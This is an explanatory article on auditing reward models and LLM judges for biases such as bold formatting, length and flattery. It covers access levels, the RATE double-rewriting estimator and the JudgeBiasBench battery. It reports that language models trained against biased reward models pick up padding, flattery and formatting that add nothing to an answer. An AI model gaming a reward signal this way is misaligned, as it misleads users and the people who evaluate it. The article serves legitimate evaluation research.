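# Measuring the biases of reward models from scores alone and from their internals

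## What are reward models and judges, and how much of one can an auditor see?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer that answer. Developers use this score to train language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its later answers score higher. A large language model (LLM) judge is a general LLM prompted to grade one answer or choose between two. Developers also use judges in training, and to rank finished systems.

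Reward models and judges can both favour traits that add nothing to an answer, such as padding, flattery or bold text, and systems trained with them pick up those traits. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained one language model against four reward models, and its answers contained more bold text and lists each time. This happened even with a reward model whose training data contained no examples of either.

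An auditor measuring such a preference depends on what the model's owner exposes, which may be only a verdict or may be the whole network.

### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which developers write guidelines and crowdworkers interpret them to choose the better answer. The network trained on these choices is normally a language model whose last layer, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, has been replaced by a single linear function. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) writes this function as r = w·h + b, where r is the reward, h is the network's last internal activation, and w is a fixed weight vector called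 the reward direction.

The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula converts the gap of 1 into a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chose B. Training corrects the gap in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B, so the correction here is nearly three times as large when the model predicted wrongly.

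The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. According to the model card of NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, a reward model with public weights, a higher score indicates a better answer only when both answers respond to the same prompt.

The same arithmetic shows how bold text can come to earn reward. If annotators compare answers that differ only in bold type and pick the bold version 60% of the time, the loss is lowest where the formula yields 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A well-trained model will therefore add about 0.41 to an answer's score for being bold, which accurately reflects the data. Real preference data also favour formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set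 and found that when only one of the two answers had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, though some of those answers were no doubt better in other ways too. A reward model can learn such a bias from very little data. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured bold text, amounting to 0.7% of the total, the rate at which the reward model preferred a bold answer to the same answer without bold rose from 57.5% to 88%.

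### Judges that write their verdicts

An LLM judge keeps the language model's output vocabulary and gives its judgment as text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes three common arrangements. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades each answer separately on a scale from 1 to some maximum. In pairwise scoring, it gets both answers in one prompt and grades each, and in pairwise ranking it only picks the better one. Judges often prefer the first or the last answer because of its position, so Wang, Zhang and Choi run each pairwise comparison twice, once in each order.

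Judges differ from reward models partly in how finely they score answers. A reward model might give an answer 1.73 with bold text and 1.32 without it, while a judge could give both versions an 8.

### The levels of access

Score-only, or black-box, measurement needs only the model's scores or verdicts on inputs the auditor chooses. White-box measurement reads or changes the model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) or its gradients, which show how a small change in the weights or activations would change the score. There are several levels of access between seeing only a verdict and having the full weights. The table shows a plain and a bold version of one answer at each level, in order of increasing access.

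| Access | What the auditor receives | What it newly permits |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict between two answers | "The bold one is better" | Counting how often bold wins over many pairs |
| Coarse grade | 7 for plain, 8 for bold | Grading an answer alone, and a rough size for the preference |
| Real-valued score | 1.32 for plain, 1.73 for bold | An exact difference for every pair, and so averages and effect sizes (differences divided by a measure of spread) |
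| Token probabilities | 60% on grade 7, 40% on grade 8 | Recovering a leaning that the printed grade or verdict hides |
| Activations and gradients | The internal numbers behind each score | Finding where the model represents bold text, and altering that to see whether the score moves |
| Full weights | The model itself | Copying it, retraining it, and testing a version that the owner cannot change |

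A lot of information can be lost at the lower levels. A judge that prints "7" has computed a probability for every possible grade. It prints 7 whether it puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 or 60% on 7 and 40% on 6, though the average grades are 7.4 and 6.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of contradictions between a judge's grades and its comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured its extent on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. On a nine-point scale, the most likely grades tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and in 35% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, the better answer had the higher average grade 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. The ties hid real preferences, and ties like these would tend to hide a slight, consistent preference for bold text.

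Token probabilities help less when the judge writes out its reasoning before grading, because the reasoning has mostly settled the grade by then. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average spread of GPT-4o's pointwise grade distributions on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without written reasoning to 0.039 with it.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent is to divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) calls the printed verdict a "one-bit degradation" of that number. A reward model has no token probabilities, because it outputs a single number instead of a distribution over the vocabulary, but that number is already a real-valued score. Access to token probabilities falls between black-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External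 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) both class it as grey-box, meaning limited access to the model's inner workings.

An auditor who can read a reward model's activations can study its internal features. *SteerRM* (2026) isolates a feature that becomes active on the double asterisks that mark bold type, whether the text is a company newsletter or an advertisement for a house. The auditor can then suppress that feature and see how the reward changes. GPT-4o-mini's automatic description of the feature refers to sections that highlight key attributes and doesn't mention formatting. Bold type and emphasis on what matters tend to occur together, so telling them apart takes some care even with access to the internals.

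Gulati and Wunder measured how much activations can add to a judge's output. They had three open models judge their own solutions to mathematics problems, then compared two ways of finding errors from the same judging pass. One used the probability of a "yes", and the other used a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from answers already known to be right or wrong. If a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the probe would have caught more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because only the probe used labelled examples, and it did worse on a dataset it had not trained on. The experiment also measured mistakes, not biases. Still, it is decent evidence that a judge's activations hold usable information that its output leaves out.

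Having the full weights mainly makes an auditor more independent. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the owner's machines but cannot copy the weights.

### Who gets which level

An auditor can see everything in the table for open-weight reward models because their developers publish the weights. This is why researchers usually study Skywork's reward models and ArmoRM. NVIDIA's model is available at several levels of access. Its weights are public, and a hosted endpoint, *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, serves it to people who don't want to run 70 billion parameters themselves. NVIDIA's annotation script rounds the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4, so a plain answer that scores 2.6 and the same answer with bold text that scores 3.0 both come out as 3.

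Proprietary language models used as judges usually give a verdict or a coarse grade. Access to their token probabilities changes over time. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, and inconsistent results with reasoning turned off. Owners have a reason to be cautious about providing them, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

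The restriction affects judges that people have good reason to use. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI systems that operate computers and found that closed models almost always did better than open-weight ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%, but the largest open-weight judges came within four points.

Outside auditors mostly cannot access the reward models in laboratories' training pipelines, even to run a single query. Christian and colleagues attribute the thin literature on reward models largely to how few have been open to study. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) had already called for developers to release more of them, at least in part. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the opinions that reward models favour, covered only open-source models small enough to run on a university's computers. Public knowledge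 of reward model bias therefore comes from a particular group of models. Extending it to private models is risky, because Christian and colleagues found large differences among ten open reward models, even between those with similar training.

Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that any audit needs, because it works on every kind of model and captures how the system actually behaves. Casper and colleagues accept that querying is useful, but object that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the outputs on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

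### When a preference is a bias

A bias is a consistent preference for an attribute (a describable trait of an answer) that should not raise the score under a stated reference standard. An auditor needs that standard because scores show what a model prefers, but neither scores nor activations can show whether it should.

Zhang and colleagues took answers containing bold text, removed the bold, and had seven models compare the two versions over 200 pairs. The bold version won 89.5% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo and 98% with ArmoRM, but only 37.5% with Zephyr. They treated 50% as unbiased because the words were the same in both versions. Yet in the human preference data they examined, people also favored bold text, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. If a reward model is meant to predict human preference, part of its preference for bold is correct prediction.

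Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of some attribute, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differs from the majority of three human annotators. Their reward models preferred answers with list structure in 89.5% of pairs, which would be a severe bias against a 50% standard, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vague answers and for jargon. For flattering answers, the models' skew was close to the human one, but miscalibration was still substantial because models and people chose flattery about equally often but often in different pairs.

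Using the majority human preference as the standard is expensive, and it repeats the majority's mistakes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a second model instead. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average reward while Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judge, prefers the version without it. They tested seven kinds of formatting on a broad mixture of prompts and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, favoured only bold text. That alone does not make bold a bias by their definition, because the judge must also prefer the version without it. A judge that favoured bold, as GPT-4 Turbo does, would not, so the method would miss a preference that both models share.

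A narrower standard is correctness. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as a systematic shift in the judgment when something irrelevant to the task changes and the quality of the answers does not. In one example, a judge compares the plain, true statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with a neatly formatted answer that claims the reverse in bold. Choosing the bold answer looks like bias, but a judge might also choose it because it cannot compare decimals. Zhou and colleagues class that as an error, meaning a failure of knowledge or reasoning. Removing the bold and asking again distinguishes the two cases. Few people would dispute this standard, but it doesn't help when both answers are right and one is merely easier to scan.

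The right standard may also vary with the request. On prompts asking for how-to guides, Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists as well as bold, though it showed no preference for lists on the broad mixture of prompts. Many readers would want numbered steps in a guide, but an auditor who pools all prompts and applies a 50% standard will record the preference for lists as a fault.

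## How can scores alone show that a trait of an answer raises its reward?

Before calling a preference a bias, an auditor has to show that the model really has it, and that it is a preference for the attribute itself and not for something that tends to accompany it. Longer answers usually contain more information, for instance, so a model that rewards information can look as if it rewards length. The auditor wants to know how much the score would change if one attribute of an answer changed and everything else stayed the same. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, express this as an average treatment effect (ATE), a standard quantity in causal inference:

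ATE = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, y₁ is an answer with the attribute, and y₀ is the same answer without it. One answer in this counterfactual pair is always missing, because each answer in a dataset either has the attribute or lacks it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls generating the ideal missing answer "intractable" and uses approximations written by a language model instead.

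Reber and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the ATE from scores alone. They test them by asking whether a reward model gives a film review a higher score for starting with a vowel. The true effect should be about zero.

### Comparing average scores

The simplest method, which Reber and colleagues call the naive estimator, needs no new text at all:

naive estimate = (average score of answers with the attribute) − (average score of answers without it)

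The naive estimate goes wrong when the attribute is correlated with something else that affects the score, a problem known as confounding. To create such a correlation, Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that started with a vowel and left the others unchanged. One review with typos, which opens "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. A clean review, which opens "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles", scored −5.2. The naive estimate from these two reviews is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which wrongly counts the effect of the typos as an effect of the vowel.

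Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong number. An auditor could compare only reviews with similar numbers of typos, but they would need to know that typos are a confounder, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Some attributes are also too rare for this method. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy considered defining bias by this kind of comparison but decided against it, partly because answers with a given attribute might almost never appear in a sample.

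### Comparing an answer with its rewrite

The next method is to have a language model write the missing half of the pair. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions such as "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", where {W} stands for a description like "longer" or "shorter". The estimate for one answer is then:

- R(original) − R(rewrite without the attribute), if the original had the attribute
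- R(rewrite with the attribute) − R(original), if the original lacked it

The effect on the treated (ATT) is the average reward that answers with the attribute would lose without it. The effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average reward that answers lacking the attribute would gain if they had it. The two can differ, since removing a useful detail might lower the reward more than adding an extra one raises it. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

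An answer and its rewrite normally share a topic, a language and most of their facts, so those can no longer confound the comparison. But GPT-4o also made changes that Reber and colleagues hadn't asked for. When it rewrote the misspelt review to start with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars"), it also corrected every typo, and the score rose to −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for that review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, still a large penalty for starting with a vowel.

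GPT-4o also made stranger unrequested edits, despite the instruction to change nothing else. When an answer took the form of a question, GPT-4o often answered the question instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to. Some texts had no sentiment to reverse. After two changes of sentiment, GPT-4o had turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "frustratingly square". Reading a sample of rewrites catches mistakes like these, but small changes of tone or grammar are much easier to miss.

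### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, leaves the unrequested edits in and tries to make them the same on both sides. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to change the attribute, and then rewrites the result to change it back. The estimate for one answer is:

- R(second rewrite, attribute restored) − R(first rewrite, attribute removed), if the original had the attribute
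- R(first rewrite, attribute added) − R(second rewrite, attribute removed again), if the original lacked it

RATE does not use the original's score. The second rewrite of the misspelt review begins "It was great to see some of my favorite stars". It starts with a vowel again, but the typos are still gone. It scores −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the RATE estimate is zero. The table shows the scores of both reviews.

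| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great…" (vowel, typos) | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "My girlfriend…" (consonant, clean) | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

The other review shows the same thing on a smaller scale. To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", although the reviewer had not said the relationship was over. The second rewrite has "My ex-girlfriend", so the invented detail is in both rewrites and cannot contribute much to the difference between them.

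Double rewriting is cheap. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE works under two assumptions. They divide an answer into the attribute W (1 if present, 0 if absent), the features Z that rewriting never affects, such as the topic, and the features ξ that rewriting may affect, such as spelling.

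The first assumption is that the rewriter's unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The new ξ comes from the same probability distribution whether GPT-4o adds the attribute or removes it. This holds if GPT-4o always makes the same change, such as correcting every typo.

The second assumption is additivity. The reward must be a sum of two parts, one that depends on W and Z and another that depends only on ξ:

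R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

In other words, a typo must cost the same number of points whether or not the answer has the attribute.

Take an answer that starts with the attribute. Its first rewrite scores A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁) and its second scores A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂), so the RATE difference is

[A(1, Z) − A(0, Z)] + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, B(ξ₂) and B(ξ₁) are equal on average and the second bracket averages to zero. The first bracket is the true effect of the attribute, because under additivity that effect doesn't depend on the spelling of the original. A single pair can still be slightly off, as the −0.1 in the table may be. If scores are bounded and answers are sampled independently, the estimate is correct on average and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many answers halves the error.

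We can use the same algebra to see when a single rewrite is good enough. Here ξ₀ describes the original's spelling and other changeable features. The single-rewrite estimate contains an error of B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁) for answers that had the attribute, and an error of the opposite sign for answers that lacked it. These errors cancel in the ATE if both groups are the same size and equally untidy. If only one group has typos, half of the typos' effect on the score remains. The table shows this as −1.0, because the typos lowered the misspelt review's score by 2.0 points.

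Reber and colleagues present the theorem's assumptions as sufficient conditions and say its purpose is "simply to show that the approach is not vacuous".

### When the assumptions fail

One of the paper's examples violates the first assumption. It comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness and other qualities. The open reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. The original answer explained that a conversation focused on treatment options for anxiety, specifically medication, and scored 0.164. When asked for an unhelpful version, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o wrote an answer that offered to assist and requested more details about the pills. That answer scored 0.040.

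The RATE estimate for this answer is 0.040 − 0.047 = −0.007, as if helpfulness slightly lowered the reward. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.164 − 0.047 = +0.117, which is surely closer to the truth. Removing the help meant deleting information, and GPT-4o could not restore it, so the second rewrite was still unhelpful. RATE is safest for attributes that a rewriter can reverse, such as an opening word or bold type. It is riskier for helpfulness, specificity and length, where rewriting in one direction deletes information.

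The first assumption also requires the second rewrite's unrequested changes to follow the same distribution as the first's, even though the second rewrite starts from text that a language model has already rewritten. Research on repeated rewriting gives some reason to doubt this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own output 15 times in a row. Each version tended to resemble the one from two steps earlier, so the odd-numbered and even-numbered versions formed separate clusters. RATE always compares an odd version with an even one. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small distortions accumulated when models translated a text back and forth, and *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that repeated passes pulled the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts towards typical values.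 None of these studies tested RATE, and most of the drift they describe took more than two passes.

Some of this error cancels if the auditor starts with both answers that have the attribute and answers that lack it. Suppose that second rewrites score 0.3 higher than first rewrites for reasons unrelated to the attribute. This adds 0.3 to the estimate for answers that had the attribute and subtracts 0.3 for answers that lacked it. The ATE is unaffected if the groups are the same size, but the ATT and ATU will be 0.6 apart, which an auditor could mistake for a real asymmetry in the model's preferences. The error does not cancel if the auditor starts with only one kind of answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and always began with an ordinary answer, added the attribute and then removed it. Any such difference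 between first and second rewrites would therefore bias their results.

The second assumption, additivity, fails when the reward model scores a rewriter's side effects differently depending on the attribute. For example, a reward model might penalize typos in a formal answer but not in a casual one, so that formality adds 1 point in clean text but subtracts half a point in text full of typos. If every answer in the dataset is full of typos, the true average effect of formality is −0.5. RATE would give an estimate of +1, since GPT-4o corrects the typos in both rewrites. Additivity also fails when the grading scale has a maximum, because an answer already at the maximum cannot gain anything.

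The +1 still correctly answers the different question of how formality affects the reward for text that GPT-4o has tidied. This may be the more useful question for an auditor who wants to know what a reward model will teach a language model, because during training the reward model will mostly score answers written by language models, which make few typos.

Auditors can look for some of these failures using scores alone. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the second rewrites would have the same distribution of scores as the originals. Reber and colleagues compared the two distributions for sentiment with ArmoRM and found a clear shift. Such a shift shows that unrequested edits affect the score, but their effects may still cancel out. A more direct test is to resample the dataset so that the attribute becomes correlated with something else, and see whether the estimate changes.

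### Experiments with a known answer

Reber and colleagues ran the full vowel experiment on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an open reward model, using IMDB film reviews. As they made reviews that started with a vowel contain a larger share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

In another experiment they replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify a text's sentiment. Like a reward model, it takes in text and returns a number, but its output should depend on how positive a review is and hardly at all on its length. They started with equal numbers of long and short reviews, positive and negative, and changed the mixture step by step until every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect increasingly included the effect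 of sentiment. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, as did the single-rewrite estimate, though the latter drifted downwards.

A single rewrite did much better here than in the vowel experiment because a model normally preserves a review's sentiment when shortening it, whereas rewriting removes typos. Both reviews in a pair therefore have the same sentiment, and a single rewrite is enough to control for it. Double rewriting is most useful when the confounder is something the rewriter tends to fix.

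In a third experiment, Reber and colleagues used ArmoRM and the HelpSteer data. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown in this setting, but it should stay constant however strongly helpfulness and complexity are correlated. As they increased that correlation, the naive estimate grew. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less.

These are good results, but the vowel experiment suits RATE particularly well. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting, so the first assumption is almost guaranteed to hold. The experiment shows that RATE removes an error of the kind it was designed for, but not how well it handles attributes like helpfulness.

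### Does length bias survive the correction?

Reber and colleagues applied the naive estimator and RATE to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They also compared FsfairX with a model that NCSOFT had designed to correct several of its supposed biases, including length bias. Measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it had appeared, and the NCSOFT model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly a product of naive evaluation.

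Eight randomly chosen answers printed in the paper show how this can happen. They come from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and appear with ArmoRM's scores for each original and both rewrites. The single-rewrite difference favours the longer version in all eight, by 0.019 on average. The RATE difference favours it in only five and averages 0.002 across the eight. Several originals are untidy forum posts, one without capital letters, so a longer rewrite of a short post is rewarded for the tidying as well as the length. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect reliably, but they fit the explanation.

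The estimated effect of length changes sign in another of the samples, about why it feels good to shake your limbs after stretching. The short original scored 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the second, shorter rewrite 0.138. With a single rewrite, length appears to add 0.013, and with RATE it appears to subtract 0.011. Some of the short rewrite's advantage may come from losing a leftover placeholder for a web link, which GPT-4o kept when lengthening the original and dropped when shortening the text again. The first assumption rules out this dependence on direction, but it is hard to avoid with length, because shortening a text means leaving things out.

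Other researchers have found that length does affect rewards, but does not always raise them. Using double rewriting, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models modestly preferred the wordier answer, scoring it higher in 60.1% of pairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead held the answer's correctness constant. For each school mathematics problem, they had a language model write a wrong solution, a correct one averaging 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477 words. They then measured how often a reward model scored each correct version above the wrong solution. An older model based on DeBERTa did so much more often when the correct solution was long. Several recent models did so less often when it was long, which means that padding a correct solution could make it score below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues connect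 this to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

This evidence suggests that naive comparisons overstate how much length raises reward, and that the remaining effect varies by model and can be negative. The studies also lengthened answers in different ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues added redundant phrases, while GPT-4o's longer answers in the RATE samples sometimes explained more, and a reward model could reasonably score the two differently.

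The 60.1% is a skew rate, which counts wins, whereas the theorem behind RATE is about the average difference in score. The rewriter's random errors cancel out in an average but not in a count. If an attribute adds 0.1 points to every answer and the errors in a typical pair are around 1 point, the version with the attribute will win only slightly more than half the time, even though the model rewards the attribute every time. Counting wins requires knowing only which answer is preferred, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could also use the skew rate on three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

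### Alternatives to double rewriting

An auditor can test some attributes without a rewriter. To find out whether reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Only the opening words differ, so there are no hidden edits to correct for. The accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

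Adding fixed text makes the cause of a score difference much clearer, but the result applies to only one way of expressing doubt. A model might react differently to "probably" or to a careful account of the evidence. The added words also make the answer longer, and no fixed phrase can make an answer more vague or more helpful. *reWordBench* (2025) similarly applies systematic transformations that should preserve either an answer's meaning or the ranking of two answers. When a simple rule can add an attribute, such as bold type, using that rule is probably better than using RATE.

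An auditor can also use several rewriters. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy mostly use single rewrites but check their findings with models from three companies. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the attribute is fully separated from other changes. Agreement among rewriters rules out the quirks of any one model as the explanation, but not habits the models share, which probably include correcting typos. Wang, Li and colleagues alternated between four models during repeated paraphrasing and found that the two-step cycle continued, which is evidence of shared habits. Several rewriters and double rewriting address different errors, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

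An auditor can also discard bad rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to ignore superficial cues, rejects a rewrite if it shares too few tokens with the original. In subjects such as mathematics and code, it also rejects a rewrite if any number has changed. Such a filter would probably catch the anxiety example, where almost nothing of the original remained. It would be less effective against light corrections of spelling or tone, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also reject many good rewrites. Filtering also changes which answers the estimate describes, because answers that are hard to rewrite drop out of the sample.

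He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, criticise RATE and similar methods because attributes chosen in advance can be too coarse and can miss some preferences, and because explaining each new pair of answers requires another round of rewriting. Neither criticism challenges the theorem. Their own method trains a language model to compare two answers and propose specific traits that might explain why one scored higher. They then test each trait by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it.

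When GPT-4o proposed the traits and FsfairX did the scoring, 45.6% of traits passed the test of adding, 43.5% passed the test of removing, and 35.6% passed both. Requiring both guards against a rewriter that improves every answer, because its improvements would make the test of removing harder to pass. But choosing the answers by their scores creates a different problem. If the rewriter's usual style earns a middling score, rewriting will tend to raise low-scoring answers and lower high-scoring ones whatever the trait, so a trait that has no effect could pass both tests. Comparing two rewrites, as RATE does, would avoid this but would require an extra rewrite for each test.

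## What goes into a battery of score-only tests, and how are models compared on it?

An auditor who compares the scores of rewritten answers learns about one attribute in one model. To find out which of several models is most biased, or whether a new version has improved, the auditor needs a battery, a fixed set of tests that each target one bias and are run the same way on every model. A battery consists of a list of biases, paired items for each bias, control items with a known better answer, and a summary statistic that the auditor chooses before testing.

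The controls are necessary because a judge that picks answers at random has no preference for bold text or anything else, and would pass every test of bias. Testers also need to know which answer is better, because a bias can raise accuracy as well as lower it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges of computer code, added cues to the judges' prompts, such as signs of authority or length. Accuracy rose sharply when a cue pointed to the correct answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one. A battery that always put the attribute on the better answer would therefore make a biased judge look like a good one.

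A comparison in which nothing has changed also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. For a battery of rewritten answers, the equivalent would be a paraphrase that adds no attribute.

### How JudgeBiasBench builds its items

JudgeBiasBench, the battery that Zhou and colleagues built, tests 12 biases in four categories. For each bias, they began with 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people marked the better answer. They then changed each pair so that a biased judge would tend to prefer the worse answer.

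| Category | Biases | Change to the pair | Final number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority (citations), beauty (formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness (specific details) | A language model rewrites an answer to bring in the attribute | 291 to 397 per bias |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | A sentence states that most people prefer the worse answer, or a phrase between the answers presents the second as a reconsidered version of the first | 500 per bias |
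| Presentation | Position | The worse answer moves to first place | 500 |
| Diversity | Gender, race | A phrase with an identity cue goes in front of the better answer | 327 and 297 |

The list leaves out some entries from earlier batteries. CALM, described in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), also covers 12 biases, but one of them is overlooking a fallacy in an answer, which Zhou and colleagues class as an error rather than a bias. They also object that CALM measures only whether a judge's verdict stays the same, not whether the original verdict was right.

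Rewriting can accidentally improve the worse answer. In one item, the user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offered a civil debate. The rewriter, asked only for attractive formatting, turned the worse answer into a useful guide to arguing well. To remove such items, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every pair that had a rewritten answer or an identity cue, and kept only the pairs where its choice still matched the original human one. This removed 209 of the 500 length items. The filter also discards items where the added attribute led Gemini to pick the worse answer, so the battery will tend to understate any bias that Gemini shares with the judge under test.

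Two doctoral students checked 100 of the surviving rewritten items and found that the attribute was present in 95% and the better answer was still better in 97%. The weakest group was formatting, where the better answer was no longer better in 2 of 16 items. That sample is tiny, but if the same share of all formatting items has the wrong answer marked as better, a perfect judge would appear to fail about 12% of them.

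On the identity items, a judge might mark down an answer because of the identity it mentions or because it opens with an irrelevant remark about its writer. Testing a similar opening remark that doesn't mention gender or race would separate the two explanations.

### What JudgeBiasBench found

The summary statistic is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), which is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong after the change:

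BSR = (choices that were right before and wrong after) / (choices that were right before)

The original pairs serve as controls, so a pair that a judge already got wrong doesn't count against it. The BSR needs only the judge's choice between two answers, so it works for LLM judges, which choose directly, and for reward models, where the higher score counts as the choice. Only nine of the 12 tests apply to reward models, because these models score each answer separately and the other three tests depend on the order of the answers, a phrase between them or a claim about which one is more popular.

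Zhou and colleagues tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the BSR in percent for six of them. The last column is a simple average over the nine biases that apply to both kinds of model.

| Model | Length | Formatting | Race | Position | All its tests | Nine shared biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 11.2 | 22.1 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
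| Kimi-K2-Instruct (LLM judge) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (LLM judge) | 66.0 | 41.1 | 21.7 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Prometheus-7B (LLM trained to judge) | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.1 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 12.5 | 22.2 | 18.0 | – | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B reward model | 30.8 | 40.4 | 55.0 | – | 25.0 | 26.2 |

Overall bias figures are only comparable between models that took the same tests. Skywork looks slightly less biased than Kimi-K2 across all the tests each model took, but more biased on the nine they share. Kimi-K2's total includes its position bias, which Skywork could not show.

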